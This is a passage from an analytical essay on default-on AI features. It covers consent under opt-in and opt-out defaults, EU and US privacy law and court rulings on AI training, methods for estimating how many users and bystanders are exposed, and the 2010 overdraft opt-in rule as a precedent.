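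Some people reject defaults out of suspicion. In the most extreme case, all 18% who declined under opt-out would have signed up under opt-in. Then only 24% would agree under both defaults, nobody would refuse under both, and true support could be anywhere from 24% to 100%. Goldin and Reck show that most people can choose one option under both defaults even when a majority prefers the other.

The experiment's third group had no default, and 79% of its members agreed to donate. Of every 100 people, 40 follow the default, and if 79% is the true level of support, 37 of those 40 want to donate. That is over 90%, compared with 70% of the people the default does not affect. But the groups were small, so the margin of error is about 11 points for the 79% and about 14 for the 70%, and people who follow the default may be no more willing to donate than anyone else. Some people in the third group may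 also have agreed because saying no to a direct question felt selfish.

Without a third group, researchers can estimate what the followers want by comparing similar people. Suppose a firm offers AI meeting notes to equal numbers of engineers and sales staff. Under opt-in, 30% of each department turns the notes on. Under opt-out, 40% of engineers and 90% of sales staff keep them. The default does not move 90% of the engineers, and a third of those want the notes. It does not move 40% of the sales staff, and three-quarters of those do. Pooling the departments gives 46% support, because engineers make up most of the people the default does not move. Giving the departments equal weight raises it to 54%. (The figures are invented.)

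The adjusted figure is right only if, within each department, people who follow the default want the same things as people who don't. Goldin and Reck doubt that this is generally true, because people with more at stake are more likely to make the effort to switch. They suggest also varying how easily people can concentrate, for example by having some memorise a ten-digit number before choosing. Applying their methods to pension enrolment, they concluded that most employees wanted to be in the plan, but that those likely to leave the firm within two years were less likely to want this.

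### What a 1% opt-out rate reveals

A company that ships an AI feature switched on for everyone gets only one of the two results the method needs. If 1% of users turn the feature off, at least 1% object to it, assuming nobody opts out just to resist the default or to remove something else in the same bundle. Anywhere from none to all of the other 99% could want it. The table uses hypothetical opt-in rates to show what the company might have learned by also offering the feature as opt-in to a random group of users.

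| Turn it on under opt-in | Unmoved by the default | Support among the unmoved | Possible support among all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.2% | 17% | 0.2% to 99% |
| 2% | 3% | 67% | 2% to 99% |
| 60% | 61% | 98% | 60% to 99% |

In the first two rows, nearly everyone follows the default, so true support could be almost any percentage. The range of possible support is narrow only when the default has little effect. In the 2025 rerun of the organ donation experiment, about 57% agreed under opt-in and 61% under opt-out, so true support in that sample was between 57% and 61%.

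Even a precise estimate of how many users want a feature would not show that any particular user had consented to it. If 90% of users wanted it, the company would have a good reason to ship it switched on, but the other 10% would not have agreed to it.

### When silence can be consent

Silence sometimes counts as agreement. If the chair of a meeting proposes moving the next one to Tuesday, asks for objections and waits, the people who say nothing have agreed. In a 1976 article on political obligation, the philosopher A. John Simmons set out when such tacit consent is genuine. People must know that others will take their silence as agreement. They must have a reasonable time to object and know how to do it. Objecting must be easy and must not leave them much worse off.

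Few default-on AI features clearly meet the knowledge condition. Among the British chatbot users surveyed in 2024, 14.1% knew they could opt out of training. Only those people could have consented by leaving training on, so at most about 14% of the group tacitly consented, whatever the opt-out rate was.

GitHub users give up less by opting out of training than Gmail users do by opting out of summaries, because Gmail's opt-out also removes the inbox tabs. Australia's health record probably came closest to meeting all of the conditions, because it had a long public argument, a deadline and a simple opt-out. Even there, some of the nine in ten people who kept a record must have missed the news.

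Leaving a feature on cannot count as consent from people who do not control the setting. Meta lets its European users object to AI training on their public posts, but the law professor Pesch (2025) notes in *AI hot mess* that neither users nor non-users can object to the use of their data in posts from other people's accounts. Pesch adds that the sender of a voice message may not know that someone has used Meta's AI to transcribe it.

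The most developed argument about whether silence counts as consent comes from organ donation, where the idea is called presumed consent. The philosopher Michael Gill defended it in 2004 by comparing the mistake of removing organs from someone who did not want to donate with the mistake of burying the organs of someone who did. Gill regards the two as equally bad, so he favors the default that causes fewer mistakes. If 40 people in 100 follow the default and 37 of them want to donate, opt-out goes against the wishes of three people and opt-in against the wishes of 37.

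The bioethicists Robert Veatch and Jonathan Pitt objected in 1995 that presumed consent is a myth. Surveys at the time suggested that many people would refuse, so a state could not honestly presume that a silent person had agreed. A state that took organs on that basis would be taking them without consent, and would have to defend the policy on other grounds. This criticism holds even if Gill's count is right, because the count supports an opt-out policy without showing that anyone who stayed silent gave permission.

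Gill's argument is weaker for AI features. He applies it to the dead, who can no longer run their own lives or be asked what they want, whereas GitHub can ask its users the next time they log in. Leaving AI training off may also go against fewer people's wishes. In noyb's German survey, 66% of Meta users opposed the use of their data for AI and 7% wanted it, though people who follow the default may not share those views. A defender of leaving training on could reply that most opponents object only mildly, or that better models benefit everyone. Email summaries might pass Gill's test, since many people may want them and a mistake is easy to undo.

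### Europe's requirement of a clear act

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must express it by a statement or a clear affirmative act. The regulation's preamble rules out silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity as consent.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, applied the requirement to pre-ticked boxes in its 2019 Planet49 ruling. Planet49 ran an online prize draw in Germany whose entry page had two boxes. Entrants had to tick one, agreeing to marketing from sponsors, to take part. The other was already ticked and allowed cookies that tracked their browsing for advertising. The court held that the pre-ticked box did not produce valid consent, because nobody could tell whether a person who left it alone had agreed to it, or had even read it. For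 the same reason, a 1% opt-out rate is poor evidence that the other 99% agreed.

The court also held that the rule on cookies applies whether or not the cookies contain personal data, and that websites must tell visitors how long cookies last and whether other companies can access them.

Requiring people to act in order to consent does not guarantee that they understand what they agree to. In *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, a legal study that predates the GDPR, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014) observes that many people click "I agree" on any statement a website shows them. He therefore wants rules that protect people even after they agree, such as limits on using data for new purposes.

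### Training without consent

Companies can use personal data without consent under the GDPR if they rely on one of its five other legal grounds, although Cole (2026) writes in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* that the GDPR requires explicit consent. One of these grounds, "legitimate interests", applies if the company has a lawful and clearly defined interest, it needs the data to pursue that interest, and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own.

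People can object to processing on this ground for reasons connected with their own situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. In practice this resembles an opt-out, but the company does not claim that people who stay silent have consented, because this ground does not require consent.

Meta relied on legitimate interests when it announced on April 14, 2025, that it would train AI on the public posts of adult users in the EU. A consumer organisation in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order to block the training. The court refused on May 23, and Meta began four days later.

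According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the court found that developing and marketing an AI assistant was a legitimate interest, and that Meta had credibly shown that alternatives such as synthetic data would not work as well. In weighing the interests on each side, the court gave Meta credit for using only public data, removing direct identifiers such as names and phone numbers, and letting people object before training began.

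The court also considered what users could expect. Meta had told them about its plans in June 2024, so people who posted after June 26 of that year could expect their posts to be used. According to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*, the court could not establish that users had expected AI training on their older posts, but it allowed Meta to use them anyway. The notice therefore partly replaced the knowledge that tacit consent depends on, without any evidence of how many people had read it.

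According to Taylor Wessing, the court suggested that a company may need to tell users less when training improves the product that collected the data, because users are more likely to expect it. On that reasoning, GitHub would have an easier case for training Copilot on Copilot sessions than Meta had for building a separate assistant from Instagram posts. But users can expect a company to train on their data without having agreed to it.

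Lawyers disagree about the ruling. Freshfields (2025), a law firm, finds it convincing and consistent with the views of the Irish regulator, which supervises Meta in the EU, and of the European Data Protection Board. Pesch calls it a judicial failure. She objects that the judges relied on informal statements from a Meta manager and gave too much weight to a one-page press release the Irish regulator issued the night before the hearing. The judges also let Meta process sensitive data, such as health information, on a ground that the GDPR does not provide for such data. Her account of the hearing comes from two people who were there, one on the consumer organisation's side.

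Pesch also doubts that objecting was easy. Meta's 2024 email to users was cryptic, and the objection form was so well hidden that content creators and news outlets published step-by-step guides to finding it. By September 2025, Meta's information page stated that the company could still train on data about people who had objected if someone else had posted it. Digi.no's *Meta trener KI på brukernes innlegg og bilder* (November 2026) reports a warning from the Norwegian data protection authority that people can object but can hardly be certain that it works.

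### After Cologne

The Cologne ruling was final in the urgent proceedings, but the parties could still bring a full case, according to heise's *Urgent decision*. Hamburg's data protection commissioner dropped his plan for emergency action against Meta, but told Computer Weekly that he still believed the training should stop and that he expected the EU's highest court to settle the matter.

A Dutch foundation then asked a court in Schleswig-Holstein to halt the training, but the court dismissed the request on August 12, 2025, because the foundation had waited too long after Meta's announcement. PPC Land's *German court confirms Meta AI training includes children's data despite protections* stresses that the dismissal did not mean the training was lawful. Only one of the two defeats was therefore a ruling in Meta's favour on grounds other than timing, and that ruling was provisional.

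EU governments may settle the question by changing the law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new article of the GDPR confirming that companies may develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests, unless another law requires consent. The draft included an unconditional right to object, so people would no longer have to give reasons (Taylor Wessing, *The EC's Digital Omnibus proposal*, 2025). The member states opposed the article in April 2026 (Agence Europe, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*), but by October 21 they had adopted a version of it.

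Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that the change would write into law a ground that companies already use but lawyers dispute. The change is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations will follow.

In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb calls the October decision "digital expropriation". ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* raises the practical objection that the right to object becomes largely theoretical after training, because there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution from a finished model. An opt-out from training can therefore protect people fully only if they learn of it and use it before training starts. The Cologne court's emphasis on objecting beforehand is consistent with this, but people who join or post later need the same chance before each new round of training.

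### Refusals that a platform sets

EU copyright law treats silence as permission for data mining unless the website owner reserves the right to it. Some Czech and Slovak online shops use a platform that refuses AI training on their behalf, which raises the question of whether a refusal is valid if the owner never chose it.

A 2025 Hamburg ruling comes close to the question. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit, for copying one of his pictures to build an AI training dataset. The picture was on a stock photo agency's website. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *Robert Kneschke v LAION* (2025), the agency's terms had barred automated programs from scraping the site since at least January 2021. The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim under an exception for scientific research, and on December 10, 2025, the Higher Regional Court also ruled against Kneschke.

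The higher court nevertheless treated the agency's refusal as the photographer's own. Lawenda explains that the agency was a licensee under a contract with the photographer, and cites the judgment to support the view that the legal status of platform defaults is unsettled. The comparison with platforms is limited, because a photo agency has a licence to market the pictures and its own reasons to protect them, while a platform that hosts a shop usually has no such rights in the shop's text and photos. The shop's owner may not have them either, if the descriptions come from a manufacturer.

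Courts could reasonably accept weaker evidence for a refusal of AI training than for consent to it, so leaving a setting alone might count as a refusal even if it cannot count as consent. A wrongly recorded refusal means that the developer must ask, which is the normal rule in copyright, while a wrongly recorded permission lets the developer copy without asking. However, shops that want AI assistants to learn about their products lose out if the default is refusal and they never notice the setting.

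Lawenda describes three designs for platforms. A preset refusal with a clear explanation protects the most sites. Asking owners to choose when they sign up gives the best evidence of a decision and would largely avoid the legal question of consent. Leaving the setting blank gives owners the most freedom, though few of them use it.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing in the Kneschke case for September 3, 2026, and had not ruled by October. The court may also have to decide what form a refusal must take, because German law recognises only machine-readable ones and the Hamburg judges called it disputed whether ordinary sentences qualify. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), written for a separate case about Google's Gemini chatbot, advises the EU's highest court on whether the data mining exception covers training language models. Szpunar also considered the questions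 about training hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, so the court may not answer them. If the exception did not cover training, developers could not rely on an owner's silence.

### Notice and opt-out in the United States

American privacy law more often lets a company proceed after telling people and giving them a way to refuse. The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. Cole found that Meta's form for objecting to AI use of personal information did not appear for US accounts. When she used software that made her appear to be in London, the option appeared, but selecting it led to an error message that the form was available only in certain regions.

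The financial privacy rules that followed the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act show how this approach defines a fair chance to refuse. Before sharing customers' information with outside companies, a bank must give them clear notice, a reasonable way to opt out and reasonable time to do it. The rules give 30 days as an example of reasonable time, and the bank must offer some way to refuse other than customers writing their own letter. These requirements resemble Simmons's conditions, except that the bank has to send the notice and does not have to show that anyone understood it.

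California's privacy law gives people a right to opt out of the sale of their personal information and of its sharing for targeted advertising. A company that trains its own model on its own customers' data usually does neither. Where the law requires consent, as it does for selling the data of children under 16, its definition is close to Europe's. Accepting general terms of use does not count, and neither does closing a message or agreeing because of a deceptive design. California's law therefore differs from Europe's mainly in requiring consent less often.

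American courts also limit how far silence can bind people to a contract. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to hold people to licence terms they would have seen only by scrolling past the download button. A company that relies on its terms of service to permit AI training has to show that users had reasonable notice of those terms.

The Federal Trade Commission has been stricter about data a company already holds. In 2004 it acted against Gateway Learning, which sold reading programmes. The company had promised not to share customers' information, then rented it out and rewrote its privacy policy. The settlement barred it from applying such changes to data it had already collected unless customers opted in. By that standard, a company that had promised not to train on users' messages would need their express agreement to train on old ones. GitHub's training rule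 avoids that problem by applying only to new data.

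## Estimating how many people are exposed

A default-on feature processes people's data whether or not they have consented, so the number of people exposed needs its own estimate. The company that runs the feature could read most of the answer from its logs. Outsiders have to build it from four quantities:

exposed account holders = accounts reached × share eligible × share left on × share whose data the feature processes.

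The estimate for Gmail's summaries starts from 3 billion accounts and narrows to adults whose language the summaries support, then to those with smart features on, and then to those who receive at least one long thread in the period. Google's default for smart features differs between two groups of countries, so each group needs its own estimate before the two are added. Someone with both a work account and a personal one is counted twice.

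### An illustrative estimate

Suppose, for illustration, that a company ships a feature to 1 billion accounts, each belonging to a different, eligible person. If the feature ships on and 1% of people opt out (the share of Firefox users who turned off all of the browser's AI features), 990 million accounts have it on. If it ships off and a third of people turn it on (roughly the share of Facebook users who had opted in to face recognition), about 333 million do. Shipping the feature on therefore adds about 657 million accounts. The two rates come from different companies and very different features, so this figure indicates scale and is not a forecast.

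The next step is to estimate how many of the 990 million have anything processed, and how many of those know it. Awareness in the table ranges from 10%, for a feature with almost no publicity, to 73%, the share of German Meta users who had heard of Meta's training plans. Among British chatbot users, 36% knew that companies train on their inputs.

| Share processed | People exposed | Exposed unknowingly if 10% know | If 36% know | If 73% know |
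|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99 million | 89 million | 63 million | 27 million |
| 50% | 495 million | 446 million | 317 million | 134 million |
| 90% | 891 million | 802 million | 570 million | 241 million |

Because the quantities are multiplied together, the one with the widest plausible range, measured as a ratio, affects the estimate most. Here that is the share processed, which changes exposure ninefold. Eligibility could easily vary fourfold, for example if a feature works in only a few languages. Opt-out rates for privacy settings ranged from 1% to 46%, which would leave the feature on for between 540 million and 990 million accounts, a ratio of less than two. Awareness changes the number of people exposed unknowingly by a factor of more than three, though it does not directly change total exposure. A notice would also prompt some people to opt out, but even tripling the opt-out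 rate to 3% would remove only another 20 million accounts.

The opt-out rate is therefore the least informative of these inputs for a feature that ships switched on, but it is the one companies have tended to publish.

The share processed also depends on the length of the period measured. Suppose a summary appears for 5% of account holders each day. If it is the same 5% every day, the monthly share is also 5%. If each day's 5% is drawn at random, the share who see at least one summary in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Real use falls between these two figures, and finding the actual share requires the company's logs.

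### People without a switch

The formula so far covers only account holders. A bystander's exposure depends on how many account holders that person deals with. If each of m recipients independently has a probability s of running the feature on the person's messages, then

chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − s)^m.

In the middle row of the table, the feature runs on 49.5% of accounts in a month. If a person writes in long threads with five account holders, there is a 97% chance that the feature summarises their words on at least one of those accounts. That chance would be 95% if 10% of account holders opted out instead of 1%, and 60% if the feature were off by default and one third opted in.

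Suppose that everyone, including another 200 million people who have no account with the company, writes to five account holders. About 193 million of those 200 million are exposed. So are about 488 million account holders whose own summaries never ran, some of whom had opted out. Total exposure is nearly 1,180 million people, compared with 495 million when only account holders' own settings count. This estimate is too high, because people in one office tend to share a setting and many people rarely write in long threads. But it shows that scattered opt-outs barely protect bystanders, whereas changing the default protects many of them.

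Newer products expose more people. Muse, a personal AI agent that Meta launched in September 2026 (separate from the Muse Image tool it withdrew in July), can connect to a user's email and calendar. Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) lists these among the most common connections and says Muse will come to the company's smart glasses in November. Muse is not default-on, because users choose to set it up, but the people they correspond with and the people in front of their glasses do not make that choice. Meta also plans a version in which even Meta could not see the user's content. This would limit what the company learns about bystanders, but Muse would still process their messages.

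### What companies mean by users

The word "users" can refer to people who were shown a feature, people who interacted with it or people who sought it out. The largest figure is for Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, which had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in June, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*. Google shows these summaries without users asking for them, so the figure almost certainly counts everyone who was shown one, including people who scrolled past.

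AI Mode, a chatbot-style version of Google Search, had more than 1 billion monthly users, and using it normally takes a deliberate step. That step may be getting smaller, since Google has merged AI Overviews and AI Mode into what Pichai (2026) calls one seamless experience in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. Google may now count a person who asks a follow-up question under a summary as a user of both. It does not disclose the overlap, so the combined audience could be anywhere from 2.5 billion to 3.5 billion people.

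More than 140 million people "engaged with" Ask YouTube, an assistant on YouTube's video pages, in June 2026. The figure covers people who interacted with the feature, but Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, did not say whether a single accidental tap counts.

User counts for standalone assistants come closest to measuring how many people sought out AI. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that the Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in the third quarter, up from 650 million a year earlier. Alphabet, Google's parent company, gave no figure for daily use. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September. The two figures are not comparable, because someone who opens an app once a month counts in Google's monthly figure but in at most one of OpenAI's weekly figures.

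The number of people counted as using Muse depends on the definition of use. Meta announced that more than 10 million people had set it up and that about 25% of them used it on any given day, which is about 2.5 million. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, based on internal data from the product's first weeks, reports more than 3 million people who typed at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million who used it "in some way". The figures are from different dates, so growth accounts for part of the difference. Meta's figure of 3.64 billion daily people covers all its apps and doesn't measure use of any AI feature. At most, it suggests how many people a new default could reach in a day.

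### Workplace counts

Workplace figures usually count purchases. Microsoft has sold more than 30 million paid licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, according to Punto Informatico's *Microsoft 365 Copilot supera i 30 milioni di licenze a pagamento*. Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* reported more than 8 million paid seats for Gemini Enterprise. Employers buy these seats, and the employees who receive them may neither want the assistant nor open it. Vivek (2026), in *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it*, reports that fewer than 4.5% of commercial Microsoft 365 customers pay for Copilot and that far fewer return to it each week.

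A count of paid Copilot licences includes people who never use the assistant, but it can also understate reach. It omits people who use Copilot Chat, a more basic assistant that Microsoft includes in Microsoft 365 subscriptions at no extra charge, even if they use it every day. In November, Microsoft began limiting how much people without a Copilot licence can use Copilot Chat (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Starts Limiting Copilot Chat Usage For Users Without Paid Licenses*). Administrators can neither see nor adjust those limits, which makes it harder for employers to work out how much of the assistant their staff get.

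### Deliberate use, measured from outside

Surveys are the best independent check on these figures. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 24% of American adults used a chatbot daily, about half the share who had ever used one. The share who used Gemini, measured in a random half of the sample, was also 24%, far below the 60% who read AI summaries in search results.

Two commercial measures are narrower in scope. The analytics firm Comscore estimates each assistant's share of prompts typed in the United States, and Rijo cites its finding that Gemini's share rose from 17% in January to 30% in June while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%. These shares don't show how many people use each assistant, because one heavy user can type more prompts than a hundred occasional ones. Comscore also did not disclose the size of its panels. Similarweb ranks chatbot websites by traffic, which leaves out phone apps and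 AI inside other products.

An earlier Pew study comes closer to measuring exposure. Pew examined 68,879 Google searches from March 2025 and reran them in April to see which results pages had an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. The summaries may not have caused the difference, because Google may show them mostly for questions that a short answer settles. The April pages may also differ from what people saw in March. Still, the method does not rely on the company, so outsiders can use it to estimate how often a feature appears if people agree to share their browsing records. It would not work for AI training, which is not visible on the page.

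### Two opposite errors

Counting everyone with a feature on as a user overstates adoption. In the worked example, if 100 million of the 990 million account holders deliberately use the feature, the larger figure is nearly ten times the real demand. Pichai made a milder version of this mistake when he announced AI Mode's billion users and added that "people love it", a remark PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* quotes with some scepticism. A billion monthly users is reasonable evidence that people try AI Mode. The 2.5 billion for AI Overviews is hardly evidence that people like them, since people cannot search in the usual way without being shown them.

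Counting only deliberate users, by contrast, underestimates exposure. A count of the 100 million deliberate users would leave out about four-fifths of the 495 million account holders whose data the feature processes, and every bystander. A regulator that judged the reach of Google's AI by the 24% of Americans who use the Gemini app would miss most of the people who read Google's AI search summaries.

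Both numbers can be valid. An investor who wants to know whether people will pay for an assistant needs the number of deliberate users, while a regulator assessing harm needs the number of people exposed. Companies have reason to give investors a large number and regulators a small one, so each figure should come with its definition.

### Complaints and incident rates

An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the number of people or uses that could have produced one. Suppose 100 people report that a summary reversed the meaning of an email. The rate is 0.1 per million among everyone with the feature on, 0.2 per million among account holders whose email it processed, and 1 per million among deliberate users. The first rate makes the feature look ten times as safe as the last. For summaries, the best denominator would be the number of threads summarised, because someone who receives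 a hundred summaries a month has more chances to receive a bad one.

The numerator has a different problem. People can report a harm only if they know the feature had something to do with it:

expected complaints = people harmed × share who know the feature was involved × share of those who complain.

When a formula of this kind predicts three complaints, the chance of receiving none is about 5%. Receiving no complaints is therefore compatible with as many as 3 ÷ (share who know × share who complain) people having been harmed. If 36% know and 1% of those complain, that is about 830 people. Among bystanders, of whom perhaps 1% would know, it is 30,000 at the same complaint rate. The complaint rate and the bystanders' 1% are invented. A lack of complaints from people who don't know a feature exists is very weak evidence that it is safe. A rise in complaints after a newspaper story is equally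 hard to interpret, because the story may have changed only how many people know.

### The 45 million threshold

User numbers can also determine which laws apply. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, places its strictest duties on services with an average of at least 45 million monthly "active recipients" in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services must assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, submit to independent audits and give researchers access to data.

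The Act defines recipients differently for different services. According to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023), a platform's recipients include anyone who sees its content, even if they only scroll past it, and anyone who supplies content, such as a trader or an advertiser. A search engine's recipients must have submitted a query and seen the results. This guidance is informal and does not bind the courts. On either definition, people who never click on an AI feature still count towards the service's total, which avoids the second error. But exposure is broader than being shown content, and someone whose data is used for training without appearing on a page is not a recipient for that reason alone.

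ChatGPT is the first prominent AI chatbot to exceed the user threshold for extra duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. Its search function had 11.2 million monthly users in the EU in the count to October 2024 and 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. The figure for the following six months was 120.4 million. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on August 31, 2026, and it has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The extra duties therefore begin about 15 months after the end of the first period in which OpenAI's published count exceeded the threshold.

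That delay matters more for default-on features, which can reach an existing audience at once. Because the Act uses a six-month average, a new service that gained 100 million European users overnight would average 33 million after two months and pass 45 million only in the third. The Commission can request figures and use other data without waiting for the next half-yearly publication. In OpenAI's case, the threshold and the steps after it caused the delay, not a lack of figures.

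In *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, OpenAI now reports 185.6 million monthly recipients for the search function and warns against relying on the figure for any other purpose. The warning is fair, because the figure leaves out chats that never search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say an earlier count of 159.1 million covers only part of ChatGPT's European users. They think it is still unclear whether the same duties will apply to the rest of the chatbot.

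The Act also counts the users of a whole service, not of each feature. Google Search was already subject to the strictest tier, so its AI summaries fall within the risk assessment without any published count of the Europeans who see them. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging. If it treats email the same way as messaging, Gmail's summaries would not trigger a duty however many people they reached.

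### What a regulator would need

No published figure for any feature discussed here supplies all the inputs of the estimate. A regulator could ask a company to report, for each AI feature and each country:

- how many accounts have the feature available, and whether it started on or off
- how many have it on because nobody changed it, how many because the person chose it, and how many because an employer did
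- how many people saw a notice about it before it started
- how many people's data it processed in a day and in a month, including for training
- how many used it deliberately, and which action counted as use
- how many turned it off within a month and within a year, and how many later had it on again without choosing to
- how many incidents and complaints the company recorded, and how many times the feature ran
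- an estimate of bystanders, with the method.

A company can count most of these from its existing records. Awareness is an exception because measuring it requires surveying a random sample of account holders. Deliberate use would also need a common definition, or companies would choose whichever suited them, as the Muse figures illustrate.

Bystanders are the hardest to count because identifying them could invade their privacy. The Commission's guidance on duplicate visitors addresses a similar problem. Companies should avoid counting a person twice where they can, but the duty neither requires nor permits them to track people to do so. A company could draw a random sample of summarised threads, count the participants without an account, publish the total and delete the list. The estimate would have a margin of error, but it would be good enough to judge whether a feature affects thousands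 of outsiders or hundreds of millions.

Someone also has to check the figures. Under the DSA, approved researchers can request internal data from the largest services to study risks to society. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to study whether AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. OpenAI will come under the same rule. Researchers could use the right to request the number of Europeans shown an AI feature and the number who asked for it, but only from services above the threshold and only to study such risks.

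## Whether laws about defaults have worked

Laws that enrol workers in a pension by default have raised membership, but they had the advantage that neither the employer nor the pension provider usually wants people to leave. A law that switched off an AI feature by default would go against the interests of the company that runs it, which is in contact with its users every day and could encourage them to switch it back on. Better precedents for such a law are those that set a default against the wishes of the companies that had to apply it.

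### The 2010 overdraft rule

When customers of an American bank spend more than their account holds, the bank can refuse the payment, or cover it and charge a fee. Before 2010 many banks covered card purchases automatically. The average fee was $27, so someone who overdrew by $20 and repaid it a week later was borrowing at an annual rate of

(27 ÷ 20) × (365 ÷ 7) × 100 = 7,039%.

In *When Nudges Fail* (2013), the law professor Lauren Willis cites a government study in which the 14% of customers who overdrew at least five times a year paid more than 90% of overdraft fees.

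The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, made overdraft cover opt-in. From July 1, 2010, for new accounts and August 15 for existing ones, banks could charge for covering a cash withdrawal or a one-off card purchase only if the customer had actively agreed. They had to send a separate notice of the fees first and offer the same account terms to people who refused. The rule did not apply to cheques or regular payments. The Federal Reserve expected most people to keep the default, citing research on automatic pension enrolment.

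Most people kept the default. Using records it collected from a group of large banks, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American regulator, found that 16.1% of accounts had opted in by the end of 2011 (CFPB, 2013). The opt-in rate varied with how often accounts had been overdrawn before the rule.

| Overdrafts and bounced payments, first half of 2010 | Share of accounts | Opted in by the end of 2010 | Saving in fees from staying out, second half of 2010 |
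|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 11.3% | not reported |
| 1 to 3 | 10.3% | 27.1% | $47 |
| 4 to 10 | 5.6% | 34.6% | $120 |
| More than 10 | 3.1% | 44.7% | $347 |

The savings column shows how much more fees fell for people who stayed out than for people who opted in. Among the heaviest users, fees fell by $453 per account for those who stayed out and by $107 for those who opted in. The second figure is subtracted because people who have had an unusually bad six months tend to have a better six months next, whatever the law does. The CFPB warns that the resulting $347 could still be too high, since people who expected to overdraw again may have been more likely to opt in.

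The rule therefore worked least well for the people it was mainly meant to protect, though it still protected the 55% or so of the heaviest users who did not opt in. If those who opted in would otherwise have saved as much as those who did not, the rule produced roughly 55% of the possible saving in this group.

Later evidence suggests that opting in was poor value for many people who overdrew often. *Data Point* (Low, Nagypál and colleagues, 2017), a CFPB study of active accounts at several of the same banks, found that 30.5% of customers with more than ten overdrafts or bounced payments a year had opted in, compared with 12.2% of other customers. The typical frequent overdrafter who had opted in overdrew 22 times a year and paid 19 fees, one of which the bank refunded. The typical one who had not overdrew 18 times and paid five fees. At $34 a fee, the typical customer who opted in paid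 $442 more a year, after the refund, for four more overdrafts.

The two groups had almost identical credit scores, so differences in their finances probably don't explain the gap. Low and colleagues think most of it comes from timing. A customer may have enough money when buying groceries but not when the payment settles two days later, because another bill has gone out by then. The bank has already approved the purchase whether or not the customer opted in, but it can charge a fee only if they did. Many people were thus paying fees on purchases that would have gone through anyway.

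### How banks won customers back

Banks made it easy to agree to overdraft cover. Willis describes stamped reply cards with one box to tick, buttons on cash machines and staff who stood beside the machines to promote the cover. Banks also phoned customers who had overdrawn often. Some online customers could not reach their accounts until they had clicked yes or no.

The rule also let banks require an answer from anyone opening an account, which turned an opt-in default into an active choice made while the bank controlled the conversation. Customers opted in on 22.3% of accounts opened during 2011, and on more than 50% of new accounts at some banks in 2012.

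Banks could ask customers to agree before the rule took effect, so they could describe the cover as something customers already had. One bank's notice read "Don't lose your ATM & Debit Card Overdraft Protection". Forms put the arguments for the cover first and the option of refusing it last. The order of the arguments had also mattered in the light bulb experiments.

Many customers misunderstood what they were agreeing to. In a survey by the Center for Responsible Lending, a group that campaigns against overdraft fees, 60% of people who had opted in said that one reason was to avoid a fee for declined card purchases, though no such fee existed. Almost half said they had opted in at least partly to stop the marketing. The group had an interest in these results, but other surveys also found confusion. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Overdraft Does Not Meet the Needs of Most Consumers* (2017), published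 when the rule was seven years old, reports that nearly 70% of people who had paid a fee on a debit card overdraft in the past year did not know they could have had such purchases declined free of charge.

The differences between banks are the best evidence that the banks' behaviour mattered. At the two banks with the highest rates, 65.6% of the heaviest users opted in, compared with 16.2% at the two with the lowest, although all four operated under the same rule. Their customers differed, but that probably doesn't explain all of the fourfold gap.

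### Willis's four conditions

Willis argues that a default meant to protect people is likely to fail when four conditions hold:

- a company opposes the default strongly enough to spend money fighting it
- the company can reach people when they are able to switch
- people find the choice confusing
- people have no settled preference.

Confusion and weak preferences normally make a default stronger, because people who are unsure keep it. But when a company opposes the default, the same confusion and weak preferences make it easier for the company to persuade people to switch. Willis calls a default that fails in this way "slippery".

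A 2009 law required credit card companies to get customers' agreement before charging them for exceeding their credit limit. Card companies disliked this too, but the same law and its regulations in practice capped the fee at $35 a month. Willis reports that most companies decided the income was not worth the effort of persuading customers to agree. She concludes that when a determined company opposes a default, the law also needs to limit what the company can gain by getting people to leave it.

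### Replies to Willis

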